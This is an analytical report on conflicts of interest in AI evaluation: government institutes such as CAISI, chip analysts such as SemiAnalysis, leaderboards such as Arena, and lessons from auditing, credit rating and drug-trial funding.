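CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight, although they contained different numbers of benchmarks. In simple averages of CAISI's published scores, GPT-5.5 leads by 20 percentage points if each area counts equally, but by 14 if each of the nine benchmarks counts equally. The lead falls to 9 points if the areas are weighted equally but cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, which had only one benchmark each, are left out.

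CAISI has good answers to the suspicion that it chose its tests to make China look weak. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. The mathematics tests, on which DeepSeek did best, were too easy to separate the leading models, which all scored above 90 percent. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind, but DeepSeek is not neutral either. Still, a government accused of breaking an agreement could reasonably propose different weights.

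The GLM-5.2 evaluation is fairly strong evidence of CAISI's good faith, because CAISI took two steps that an evaluator trying to embarrass Z.ai would have had little reason to take. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI used the developer's own prompt for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also reproduced two of the developer's published results to check its setup.

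Chinese evaluators would have trouble repeating the part of this work in which CAISI tested several American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. An evaluator with only the public versions would probably get lower scores on cyberattack tasks and conclude that the American lead was smaller. CAISI, by contrast, can download Chinese open models and run them on its own servers. The American companies' cooperation makes CAISI's measurements better but harder for a rival to check.

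### How each side reports the gap

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind, down from about 9 percent in May. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research group, which makes it more persuasive than an estimate from a Chinese ministry would be. The 3 percent figure is compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight months, because it followed a newer DeepSeek release and a small difference in scores can take months to close.

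American estimates are viewed with suspicion in China. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation of a Washington think tank's report, opens by warning readers that the report does not represent objective facts. The think tank put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind, a range that includes CAISI's estimate. It also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, which would leave little time to check the results.

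Some of the American politicians who fund CAISI already favor American AI over Chinese AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and its first set of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". Chinese officials will have these views in mind when they read CAISI's next evaluation, even if CAISI's staff ignore them.

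### Government control over publication

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. The executive order told other agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI keep publishing, partly because its work had publicly shown how Chinese models compared with American ones (Budd, 2026).

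CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and the Kimi K3 results six days later. Either the pause was short or it did not cover Chinese models. The second would hurt CAISI's credibility more, because a government that publishes its rivals' weaknesses but classifies those of its own companies can mislead the public even if its reports are accurate.

CAISI already treats the two groups differently to some extent. Under agreements that NIST (2026) announced in May, American companies can give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and CAISI can test them in classified settings and help the companies improve them. An American developer can therefore learn about a flaw privately, while Z.ai may learn about one from a public CAISI report. CAISI does publish American scores for comparison, but it could answer this criticism better by publishing full reports on leading American models in the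 same format.

The government also controls who runs the institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as director after four days. Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and resigned in July, leaving NIST's director in charge, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These changes do not show that anyone altered a finding. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and an institute whose leadership depends on the administration cannot meet that standard.

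### Joint testing without China

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of government AI safety institutes. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China is not a member. The network runs joint tests and has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluation.

Joint testing is good at catching one institute's mistakes. It is much less useful against an interest that all the institutes share. Suppose that each institute's estimate of China's lag equals the true lag $x$, plus a shared bias $b$, plus an error of its own. The average of $k$ estimates is

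$$x + b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k}{k}$$

If four institutes make independent errors of typically two months, averaging their estimates reduces the error to about one month. Averaging does not reduce a two-month bias that all four share, and their close agreement makes the biased estimate look more certain.

The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 jointly, outside the network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that they ran only a selective set of tests. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. British participation makes a simple error less likely, but both governments worry about Chinese cyberattacks. Lutnick still presented the joint result as proof of American leadership.

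Members with less at stake in the rivalry, such as Kenya and Singapore, could make joint results more credible if they helped choose the tests and ran some of them independently. Chinese participation would help more, even if Chinese evaluators were as biased as everyone else. Their bias would probably point the other way, and the disagreements would show which results needed checking. For a first attempt, American and Chinese institutes could download the same open models, such as gpt-oss and GLM-5.2, run the same public tests and publish their scores on the same day. China would not have to join the network to do this.

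## Analysts and leaderboard companies that sell to the firms they measure

Government institutes mostly test models. Figures on chips and data centers come largely from commercial analysts, whose customers include many of the companies they write about. Leaderboard companies also sell to companies they measure. SemiAnalysis, which Dylan Patel started on his own in 2020, is the clearest example of such an analyst.

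### From a free newsletter to paid data

An analyst like Patel first publishes for free and adds paid products later. Good free articles attract engineers and investors, and people in the industry start to share information with the author. SemiAnalysis calls its free newsletter "the public layer" of its work. Subscribers to its Core Research also get weekly reports on what each development means for particular companies' earnings. Institutions can pay separately for industry models, which forecast figures such as chip shipments and network spending. The company also does retained advisory work and custom projects, according to AI Engineer's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

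SemiAnalysis lists three groups of readers for Core Research: investors, chip and cloud companies that want to know what their competitors are building, and policy teams that follow export controls. A chipmaker can therefore supply information for an estimate, appear in it and pay to read it. Patel has also reportedly invested in about 20 start-ups. The seriousness of that conflict depends more on which companies they are than on how many, because a stake in a chip company would be a much bigger problem than one in a software company unrelated to his research.

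Each of these parties could influence an estimate of chip production. SemiAnalysis's accelerator model starts with the silicon wafers entering a factory and ends with the computing power that customers install. The first step, much simplified, is

$$N = W \times d \times y$$

where $W$ is the number of wafers, $d$ the number of chips cut from each, and $y$ the yield, or share of chips that work. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers with 60 large chips on each. At a yield of 50 percent it makes 3 million working chips, and at 70 percent it makes 4.2 million. Manufacturers guard their yields closely, so the analyst has to infer $y$ or hear it from someone who may gain from a high or low figure.

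| Party | What it would like others to believe | Likely error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Its products will arrive on time and its rivals' will not | Own output too high, rivals' too low |
| Chipmaker lobbying against export controls | The controls do not work | Chinese output too high |
| Cloud company seeking tenants or loans | Its data centers will open on schedule | Capacity too high or too early |
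| Cloud company bargaining with a chipmaker | It could easily buy elsewhere | Rival chips look better than they are |
| Investor who owns the shares | Demand will keep growing | Output and demand too high |
| Investor betting against the shares | Trouble is coming | Output too low, delays too long |

These interests bias estimates in different directions, but the biases don't necessarily cancel out. In a boom, more investors own AI shares than bet against them, and companies are keener to talk about their successes, so an analyst who averaged what everyone said would probably be too optimistic. Analysts also want attention, and a surprising figure attracts more of it than an expected one.

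SemiAnalysis is skeptical of some of the optimism about data centers. It says US projects waiting for large grid connections now total more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts), about twice the figure it gave in December 2025. It considers the vast majority highly speculative and leaves improbable projects out of its timelines. But it uses the same reasoning to dismiss talk of widespread delays, a conclusion that presumably pleases chipmakers and large cloud companies. It argues that many of the supposedly late projects were never realistic.

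Whoever pays for it, an estimate that counts every unlikely project as zero will tend to be too low, even if the analyst judges each project correctly. If only 2 percent of the capacity in a 1,000-gigawatt queue were eventually built, that would still be a significant 20 gigawatts.

### The chip benchmark and its suppliers

In October 2025, SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMax, now called InferenceX, a free benchmark of how fast and cheaply different chips run AI models. Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and others contributed chips worth tens of millions of dollars, according to TBPN's *Dylan Patel launches InferenceMax* (2025). Nvidia and AMD, whose chips the benchmark compares, also provided hardware, and their engineers helped get the best performance out of it. By August 2026, the benchmark was running on more than 1,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis had spent over $3 million on data for a single workload,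 which imitates long coding sessions.

The engineers' help matters as much as the free hardware. A chip's speed depends heavily on its software, so a company that assigns fifty engineers to the benchmark can expect a better score than one that assigns five. That may be fair, since customers also benefit from better software, but the score becomes misleading if the engineers tune the software for the benchmark alone. SemiAnalysis criticizes other benchmarks for this and calls its own "independent, vendor neutral, reproducible". It publishes the settings, logs and results, so anyone with the same chips can repeat a test. Outsiders have less influence over which workloads it includes, and this choice affects the scores. For example, chips and software that handle a lot of stored context well do better on long coding sessions.

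Both main suppliers could advertise the first results, because Nvidia led on most measures and AMD did better on cost for some open models. Both companies published posts about the benchmark on the day it launched, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ In the Media*. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised a newer version that gave Nvidia top marks at the company's conference in March 2026. Patel told The Information that Huang had shown a slide with the SemiAnalysis logo and talked about it for five minutes. Such publicity is valuable to a research firm, and Nvidia could withhold it next time.

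SemiAnalysis also rates cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Its ClusterMAX system sorts them into five tiers, from Platinum to UnderPerform. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) stated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that no client's payments were related to any rating, directly or indirectly. According to Fluidstack, a cloud company with a Gold rating, the second edition covered 84 providers and placed only six in the top two tiers. A firm that sold good ratings would probably give out more of them, although scarcity also makes a top rating more valuable to its holder. CoreWeave, the only company to earn Platinum three times, advertises this record on its page *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*, beside a conversation between Patel and CoreWeave's chief technology officer. SemiAnalysis could make its claim about payments easier to assess by marking which of the 84 companies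 are clients.

### Criticism of AMD and Nvidia

SemiAnalysis has harshly criticized companies whose goodwill it needs. In December 2024, after five months of tests, it reported that bugs in AMD's software made the company's MI300X chip very hard to use for training AI models. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, discussed fixes with Patel in response. AMD later lent chips for SemiAnalysis's benchmark and scored well in some areas. AMD had spent the intervening months improving its software, and the published tests let other owners of AMD chips check the scores, so the good results need not have been a reward for the loan.

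SemiAnalysis's reports on Nvidia are better evidence of its independence from Nvidia than its criticism of AMD, because Nvidia benefits when AMD looks weak. Patel said Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published part of what it planned to announce. A few days after Huang's praise in March, Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's Rubin chips.

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported on X that Nvidia's Kyber rack, a cabinet that links 144 of its future Rubin Ultra chips, would arrive more than a year late, in 2028, because a large circuit board was hard to manufacture. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," but would not tell Tom's Hardware whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one (*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026).

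The reports on Nvidia make it hard to believe that Nvidia simply controls what SemiAnalysis publishes. They do less to dispel a second worry, that an analyst whose clients trade on news has a reason to produce news that moves prices. After the Kyber report, shares in several Asian suppliers fell by between 10 and 18 percent, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. SemiAnalysis did not cause all of the fall. Some of these shares had risen several hundred percent that year, and a fund manager attributed the weakness mostly to investors taking profits.

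### The optics report and the photonics fund

In early June 2026, SemiAnalysis sent its institutional clients a negative report on co-packaged optics, a technology that moves data between chips with light instead of electricity. The firm predicted that mass production would slip to 2028 or 2029, and shares in optics companies fell in Taiwan and the United States. On June 30, the fund company Tema listed two funds it had launched with SemiAnalysis, one for memory companies and one for optics companies. TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底* (2026) reports that many critics accused SemiAnalysis of being "player and referee" by talking the shares down before helping to launch a fund that would buy them.

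The theory behind the accusation is weak, although the timing looks bad. A company opening a fund for a sector wants investors to be enthusiastic about it, and a gloomy report four weeks earlier would be likely to discourage them. The Kyber report came out five days after the optics fund opened and included more bad news for the technology. In it, SemiAnalysis expected the optical version of a key Nvidia switch to be ready no sooner than the generation after Rubin. A firm trying to lift its own fund would have left that out. TechNews may not be neutral either, since it carries a column by the Topology Research Institute, which belongs to TrendForce, a competitor of SemiAnalysis.

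Critics of the report also had interests. Gilad Shainer, an executive at Nvidia, which sells these switches, told Kim that the company was ready to ship the technology and would increase production in the second half of 2026 (*Nvidia Executive Is Bullish on CPO Rollout, Seemingly Refuting SemiAnalysis Narrative*). A J.P. Morgan analyst called the fears about delays "likely overblown" after talking to suppliers, who had reason not to encourage them. The analyst's comments concern links between racks, where Nvidia was about to start (Nguyen, *Missed the rally in optical stocks*). For the links that join chips into one large system, Shainer also named the generation after Rubin, so the two sides may have disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

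The funds create a more lasting conflict of interest than the one in June. Tema ETFs' *Tema Launches Memory ETF (DISK) and Photonics & Optical ETF (LAZR)* (2026) gives the annual fee as 0.75 percent of assets. If the two funds grew to $1 billion, they would bring in $7.5 million a year, and a 10 percent rise in the value of their holdings would add $750,000 a year. Tema does not explain in its announcements how SemiAnalysis is paid. If SemiAnalysis receives part of the fee, it gains whenever investors become more hopeful about memory and optics, both of which it sells forecasts on. It could remove most of this incentive by taking a fixed payment instead.

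SemiAnalysis strengthened its ties to the stock market in September 2026 by buying Citrini Research, an investment newsletter with about 260,000 subscribers. Earlier that year, a Citrini report on AI and white-collar jobs had set off a sell-off in software shares. According to 董's *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*, Bloomberg's sources said that Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, planned to start his own fund. Van Geelen declined to comment. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported that by late October Citrini had sold much of its chip holdings, was betting against Google and some chip shares, and owned Meta shares. Google supports SemiAnalysis's chip benchmark and makes chips that compete with Nvidia's. Van Geelen stayed on as Citrini's chief executive, and the two businesses remain partly separate. They would need a firm rule to keep Citrini from seeing benchmark results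 before the public does.

### Other suppliers of chip data

Two competitors use different kinds of evidence. TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm best known for its figures on memory chips, collects prices and production plans from makers and buyers. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, buys chips, opens them and examines them under microscopes. It sells its findings to customers including chipmakers and lawyers looking for patent infringement.

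| Supplier | Main evidence | Main customers | Can an outsider check the figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Industry contacts, supply chain data, its own chip tests | Investors, chipmakers, cloud and AI companies | Chip tests yes, with the same hardware; production estimates mostly no |
| TrendForce | Surveys of makers and buyers | Memory and electronics companies, investors | Usually only later, when companies report results |
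| TechInsights | The chips themselves | Chipmakers, patent lawyers, investors | Yes, with the same chip and a good laboratory |

Epoch AI lists its commercial partners and the work they paid for, but none of these three companies does the same for its clients. This matters least for TechInsights, because another laboratory could check its findings by opening the same product. In 2024 TechInsights opened a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which US export controls barred from supplying such chips to Huawei. But a teardown can't show how many of these chips Huawei had, so a government that wanted to know would still need an estimate of the kind SemiAnalysis sells.

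A buyer would learn much more about an analyst's reliability from a long record of its forecasts checked against outcomes than from a list of its clients. For example, TrendForce expected that HBM4, a new type of memory for AI chips, would not reach volume production before the end of the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia countered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay* that its suppliers remained on track for production shipments in the second half of 2025. Micron, one of three suppliers, began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin systems in March 2026, according to one of its executives at a conference covered by S&P Global (2026). TrendForce was therefore closer than Nvidia about Micron. This doesn't settle the matter for the other two suppliers, and the dispute was partly about whether "production shipments" and "volume production" mean the same thing.

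### Arena and the Leaderboard Illusion study

Arena depends on fewer customers than an analyst does, and the AI companies that pay it for private evaluations also compete for the top places in its public ranking. Its chief executive has said that nobody can pay to get on or off the leaderboard. Arena also shares investors with companies it ranks. Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led Arena's first large funding round in 2025, has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Lightspeed, another early backer, has invested in Anthropic. Arena's investors benefit if companies keep treating the ranking as important, though those with stakes in several rivals have no obvious reason to favor one of them.

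*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on whether Arena treated companies equally. It analyzed about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025, and found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Arena also showed some companies' models to visitors more often, which gave those companies more data on what voters liked. Google received an estimated 19.2 percent of the data, OpenAI received 20.4 percent, and 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent.

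Singh and colleagues tested how much such data help by training a small model with and without them and comparing each version with another model on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena questions. The small model won 23.5 percent of comparisons without the data and 49.9 percent with them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells models that compete with those of Google and OpenAI, so they also had an interest in this result.

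The advantage from private testing has two parts, the first of which is luck. If a company submits $n$ equally good versions and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score will on average exceed the true one by $c_n\sigma$, where $c_n$ grows slowly with $n$. For 27 versions, $c_n$ is about 2, so with a $\sigma$ of 5 points the company gains about 10 points. On Arena's scale, that is the difference between winning 50 and 51.4 percent of votes. This gain is small but sometimes enough to change the order at the top, and it shrinks as new votes come in after the release.

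The second part does not fade, because a company can use private tests to find the version that voters like best. Arena defended this practice in its reply, arguing that any company may submit versions for testing, that it is not unfair if one company chooses to submit more than others, and that helping developers find out what people prefer is part of the point. It also objected that the study had understated the share of open models on the leaderboard, and that the jump to 49.9 percent came from a test with an AI judge instead of human voters. The last objection is fair, because the experiment shows that Arena data help a model do well on Arena-like questions, but not how much they raise its place in the real ranking.

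The effect can be large. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on Arena's leaderboard for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released came 32nd, a drop too large to be explained by luck in the voting. In response, Arena tightened its rules and said that Meta had not met its expectations.

All of this happened before Arena started selling evaluations in September 2025, so the wish to please paying customers cannot have caused it. Arena already depended on the big companies for the newest models, and the paid business adds a financial dependence. A company that buys a private evaluation wants accurate results, since it gains nothing by misleading itself. But it also learns what Arena's voters like, which could help it raise its public rank. Arena could let readers judge this advantage by publishing, next to each model's rank,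 how many private versions its maker had tested and whether the maker was a customer.

### Artificial Analysis and Scale AI

Artificial Analysis compares AI models on quality, speed and price. Its founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, told the podcast *Latent Space* in January 2026 that the company earns money from subscriptions to its research and from private tests for AI companies, and that no one pays to appear on the public site. It runs the tests itself. To make sure that companies aren't serving it a better model than ordinary customers get, it also uses accounts that don't reveal its identity, an inexpensive safeguard that other testers could copy.

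Artificial Analysis has much the same conflict of interest as Arena, but it relies mainly on fixed tests, many of them public, so a skeptic with enough money can rerun them. It also combines the results into a single index, using weights it chooses. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross provided early funding. Friedman, who had also paid for the FrontierMath pilot, joined Meta in 2025, and Artificial Analysis ranks Meta's models.

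Scale AI has a more direct tie to Meta. Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety made Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Meta then bought a 49 percent stake in Scale for about $15 billion, valuing the company at roughly $29 billion, according to Gizmodo. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and other senior staff, according to The Verge's *Scale AI still exists and it’s suing an ex-employee over corporate espionage*.

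The exam came out in January 2025, about five months before Meta's investment, so the stake cannot have influenced the original questions, but it could affect what happens to them now. The makers kept some questions private as a holdout set, and a company half-owned by Meta should not guard questions used to test Meta's models. The Center for AI Safety could hold them alone. Scale also has an older conflict of interest because it sells training data to AI companies, and a hard exam that reveals a weakness creates demand for data to correct it.

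### Whether customers who lose money reward accuracy

Analysts have a good answer to all these suspicions. An investor who buys shares because of a wrong forecast loses money and may cancel the subscription, and a cloud company that orders the wrong chips loses even more. A foundation or a ministry is seldom hurt as directly by a mistake. Customers also have opposing interests. If SemiAnalysis skewed its figures to please Nvidia, it would mislead investors who bet against Nvidia, as well as Nvidia's customers and competitors.

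The answer works best for figures that customers can soon compare with reality, such as next quarter's shipments, and less well when a client mainly pays to be early. SemiAnalysis advertises that its subscribers hear of developments before the rest of the market. An investor who had bet $10 million against Kingboard Laminates, a Hong Kong supplier, just before the Kyber report would have gained $1.8 million when the shares fell 18 percent, even if Nvidia later delivered every rack on time. SemiAnalysis posted that report publicly, and nothing indicates that any client saw it first. The optics report, however, went to institutional clients, as investment research usually does.

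An analyst can't profit from false alarms for long, because reports move prices only while investors believe them. But analysts don't need to be very accurate. An investor who makes many equal bets at even odds and wins 60 percent of them earns an average of 20 cents per dollar bet. A source that is right 60 percent of the time is therefore well worth paying for, and its customers may not complain about its mistakes.

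The market also corrects only the errors that cost somebody money. Soon after Meta bought its stake in Scale, Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had reason to worry that Meta might learn about Google's research through Scale, but a biased question in Humanity's Last Exam would have cost Google very little. Investors have a financial reason to check a forecast of Nvidia's sales, but few would lose money if an analyst miscounted the chips in a military data center.

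## Payment arrangements and the evidence on what they do to findings

There are only a handful of cases in AI measurement in which a payment could have changed a finding, and nobody knows what the same organization would have published under other terms. Environmental auditing, credit rating and medical research have longer histories, and researchers in all three fields have compared findings under different payment arrangements. In environmental auditing, a randomized trial tested a replacement for "auditee pays", the arrangement in which the organization being examined pays its examiner.

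### A randomized trial of auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred audit firms from keeping the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

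Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the reports unreliable, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

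The trial covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff of independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
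4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories that had kept the old arrangement. The auditors had reported 93 percent of particulate (soot and dust) readings as within the legal limit, but only 41 percent of the repeat readings met it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeats. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

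The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Firms that worked under both arrangements at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories with the new arrangement, so the reduction did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, because auditors under the new arrangement reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just below the limit, while 14 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range.

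Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audits it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the factories with the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator enforced the limit, since accurate readings changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was just above.

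### Which part of the package did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the repeat measurements together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately.

Reported pollution at the treated factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms whose readings the colleges had recently repeated also became more accurate at factories under the old arrangement. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative.

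They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee alone would let auditors pocket the difference. Repeat measurements alone would be weak if factories could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep winning business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. This trial therefore offers little support for an AI fund that copies only the central pool and lets each company pick its evaluator.

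Duflo and colleagues raised the money in the pool for the study rather than collecting it from the factories. The trial is good evidence for cutting the tie between auditor and factory, but it did not test a levy, under which the factories would have paid into the pool and perhaps demanded a say in running it.

The repeat measurements are both the most useful part of the design for AI and the hardest to copy. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model within days, with the same tools and budget. If a pool repeats each result with a probability of 20 percent, an evaluator who shades $k$ results has at least one of them repeated with probability

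$$1 - 0.8^k$$

For five shaded results, this comes to 67 percent. Repeating a result exposes the shading only if the shading is larger than the normal variation between runs, but an evaluator can't know in advance which results the pool will repeat.

A funding pool that paid bonuses for accuracy could only reward results that someone can check later. Evaluators would then have a reason to neglect questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how likely a model is to escape human control or how large an undeclared training run is. These include some of the most important questions about AI. It would be better to pay a flat fee for such judgments and require a second evaluator to examine the same evidence independently.

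Randomly assigning AI evaluators would also be harder. Forty-two audit firms took part in the trial's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized organizations and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating advanced AI. Many of these organizations cover a single risk, such as biological weapons or deception. Choosing at random between two or three qualified evaluators is still better than letting the company choose, but each company could guess which one it would get. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's accounts. Longer assignments would suit work like METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

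### Credit ratings

Bond issuers pay some rating agencies, and investors pay others. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Differences between companies can't explain this gap, since both agencies rated the same ones. The agencies' methods might explain a constant gap, but it is less obvious why they would produce one that grows with the business at stake.

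A second study from 2011, by Griffin and Tang, examined one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are investments backed by pools of loans or other debt. The team that monitored these investments judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. An evaluator could apply this finding at little expense by having staff who never deal with the client review each report before publication.

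Neither study was a randomized trial, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat trial. They are closer to AI measurement in one respect, because a credit rating, like many AI evaluations, is a judgment about an uncertain future. But analysts can check ratings against thousands of bonds that were eventually repaid or defaulted. AI evaluations are harder to check because companies replace their models within months, and if a catastrophe that evaluators considered unlikely doesn't happen, they may have been right or just lucky.

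The Strobl and Xia comparison could be repeated with AI benchmarks. A researcher would take models that a company-paid tester and a customer-paid tester had both scored under the same conditions, and check whether the gap between their scores grew with the company's spending on the tester it paid. This would require testers to publish what each client pays.

US reforms of auditing and credit rating have mostly not changed who pays. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required issuers to pay up front. This stops an issuer from withholding the fee after an unwelcome rating, much as Apollo Research refuses work if its pay depends on the result. But agencies still have an incentive to please issuers in the hope of another contract. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, argued for requiring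 companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 auditing reform did not include this rule.

### Drug and device studies

The medical evidence covers far more studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a systematic review of 75 papers, many of which compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results on whether a product works (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. Data on harmful side effects were too sparse to show a difference.

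Part of the gap could arise because companies pay to test their most promising products. The reviewers nevertheless attribute it to sponsorship, which goes somewhat further than a comparison of studies that companies chose to fund can establish. (One of the reviewers is Lisa Bero, whose work with Grundy on conflicts of interest makes a similar argument, so the two are not independent opinions.)

The reviewers could not explain the gap with the usual checks for bad methods. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (hiding from patients or researchers who receives the treatment). A checklist for benchmarks may therefore not detect a funder's influence. A study can pass every item and still compare a new drug with a weak alternative, just as OpenAI's chart compared o3 with older models tested under different conditions.

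Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, so a reader with little time is better off reading the scores before the summary. The same applies to government-funded evaluations, as Lutnick's remarks on the DeepSeek evaluation showed.

The drug figures don't indicate how large the bias in AI measurement might be. A drug company wants to show that its product works and is safe. An AI company would like a high score in mathematics, a low score for help with biological weapons and, under a treaty, a low estimate of training compute. An AI version of the Cochrane review would have to record which result the payer wanted in each case before it could count how often the findings matched.

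### Alternatives to auditee pays

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business users and industry-wide levies as possible alternatives to payment by the company being examined. They do not recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. The table describes typical versions of these arrangements and adds endowments and foundations.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the measurer | Who sets the fee | Who can end it |
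|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | The company | Company and measurer negotiate | The company, by not ordering again |
| Compulsory levy | The levy's administrator | The administrator | The legislature |
| Voluntary levy | The fund's administrator | The administrator | Each company, for its own share |
| Regulator-run pool | The regulator | The regulator | The government |
| Insurers | The insurer | Insurer and measurer negotiate | The insurer, or a company that changes insurers |
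| Users | The users | Users and measurer negotiate | The users |
| Endowment | The measurer's own board picks its work | The board sets the budget | Nobody outside, while the money lasts |
| Company money through a foundation | The foundation | The foundation | The companies, by giving no more |

A regulator-run pool looks most like the arrangement in Gujarat. It ends a company's power to choose a lenient evaluator but gives the government a similar power. Officials reportedly told the US institute CAISI to pause its public reports, and they did not need a contract with it to do so. Evaluators in a pool would be better protected from such pressure if the regulator had to draw them at random from an approved list and could not block publication.

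Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a good reason to want accurate findings. The German inspection organization TÜV grew out of an association that both inspected and insured boilers. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded it after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, as Koivula and Tlaie recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). Boilers were numerous and their accidents were local, so an insurer could survive each accident and learn from it.

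Neither condition holds for the worst AI risks. An insurer with $1 billion in capital goes bankrupt whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion, so it has little reason to pay for a careful estimate of the larger figure. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance will encourage good assessments only if the law clearly makes developers liable for harm. Insurers also need a company's risk assessment only for themselves and may never publish it. (Two co-authors of Brundage's paper, which calls insurers "natural principals for auditing services", work for the AI Underwriting Company.)

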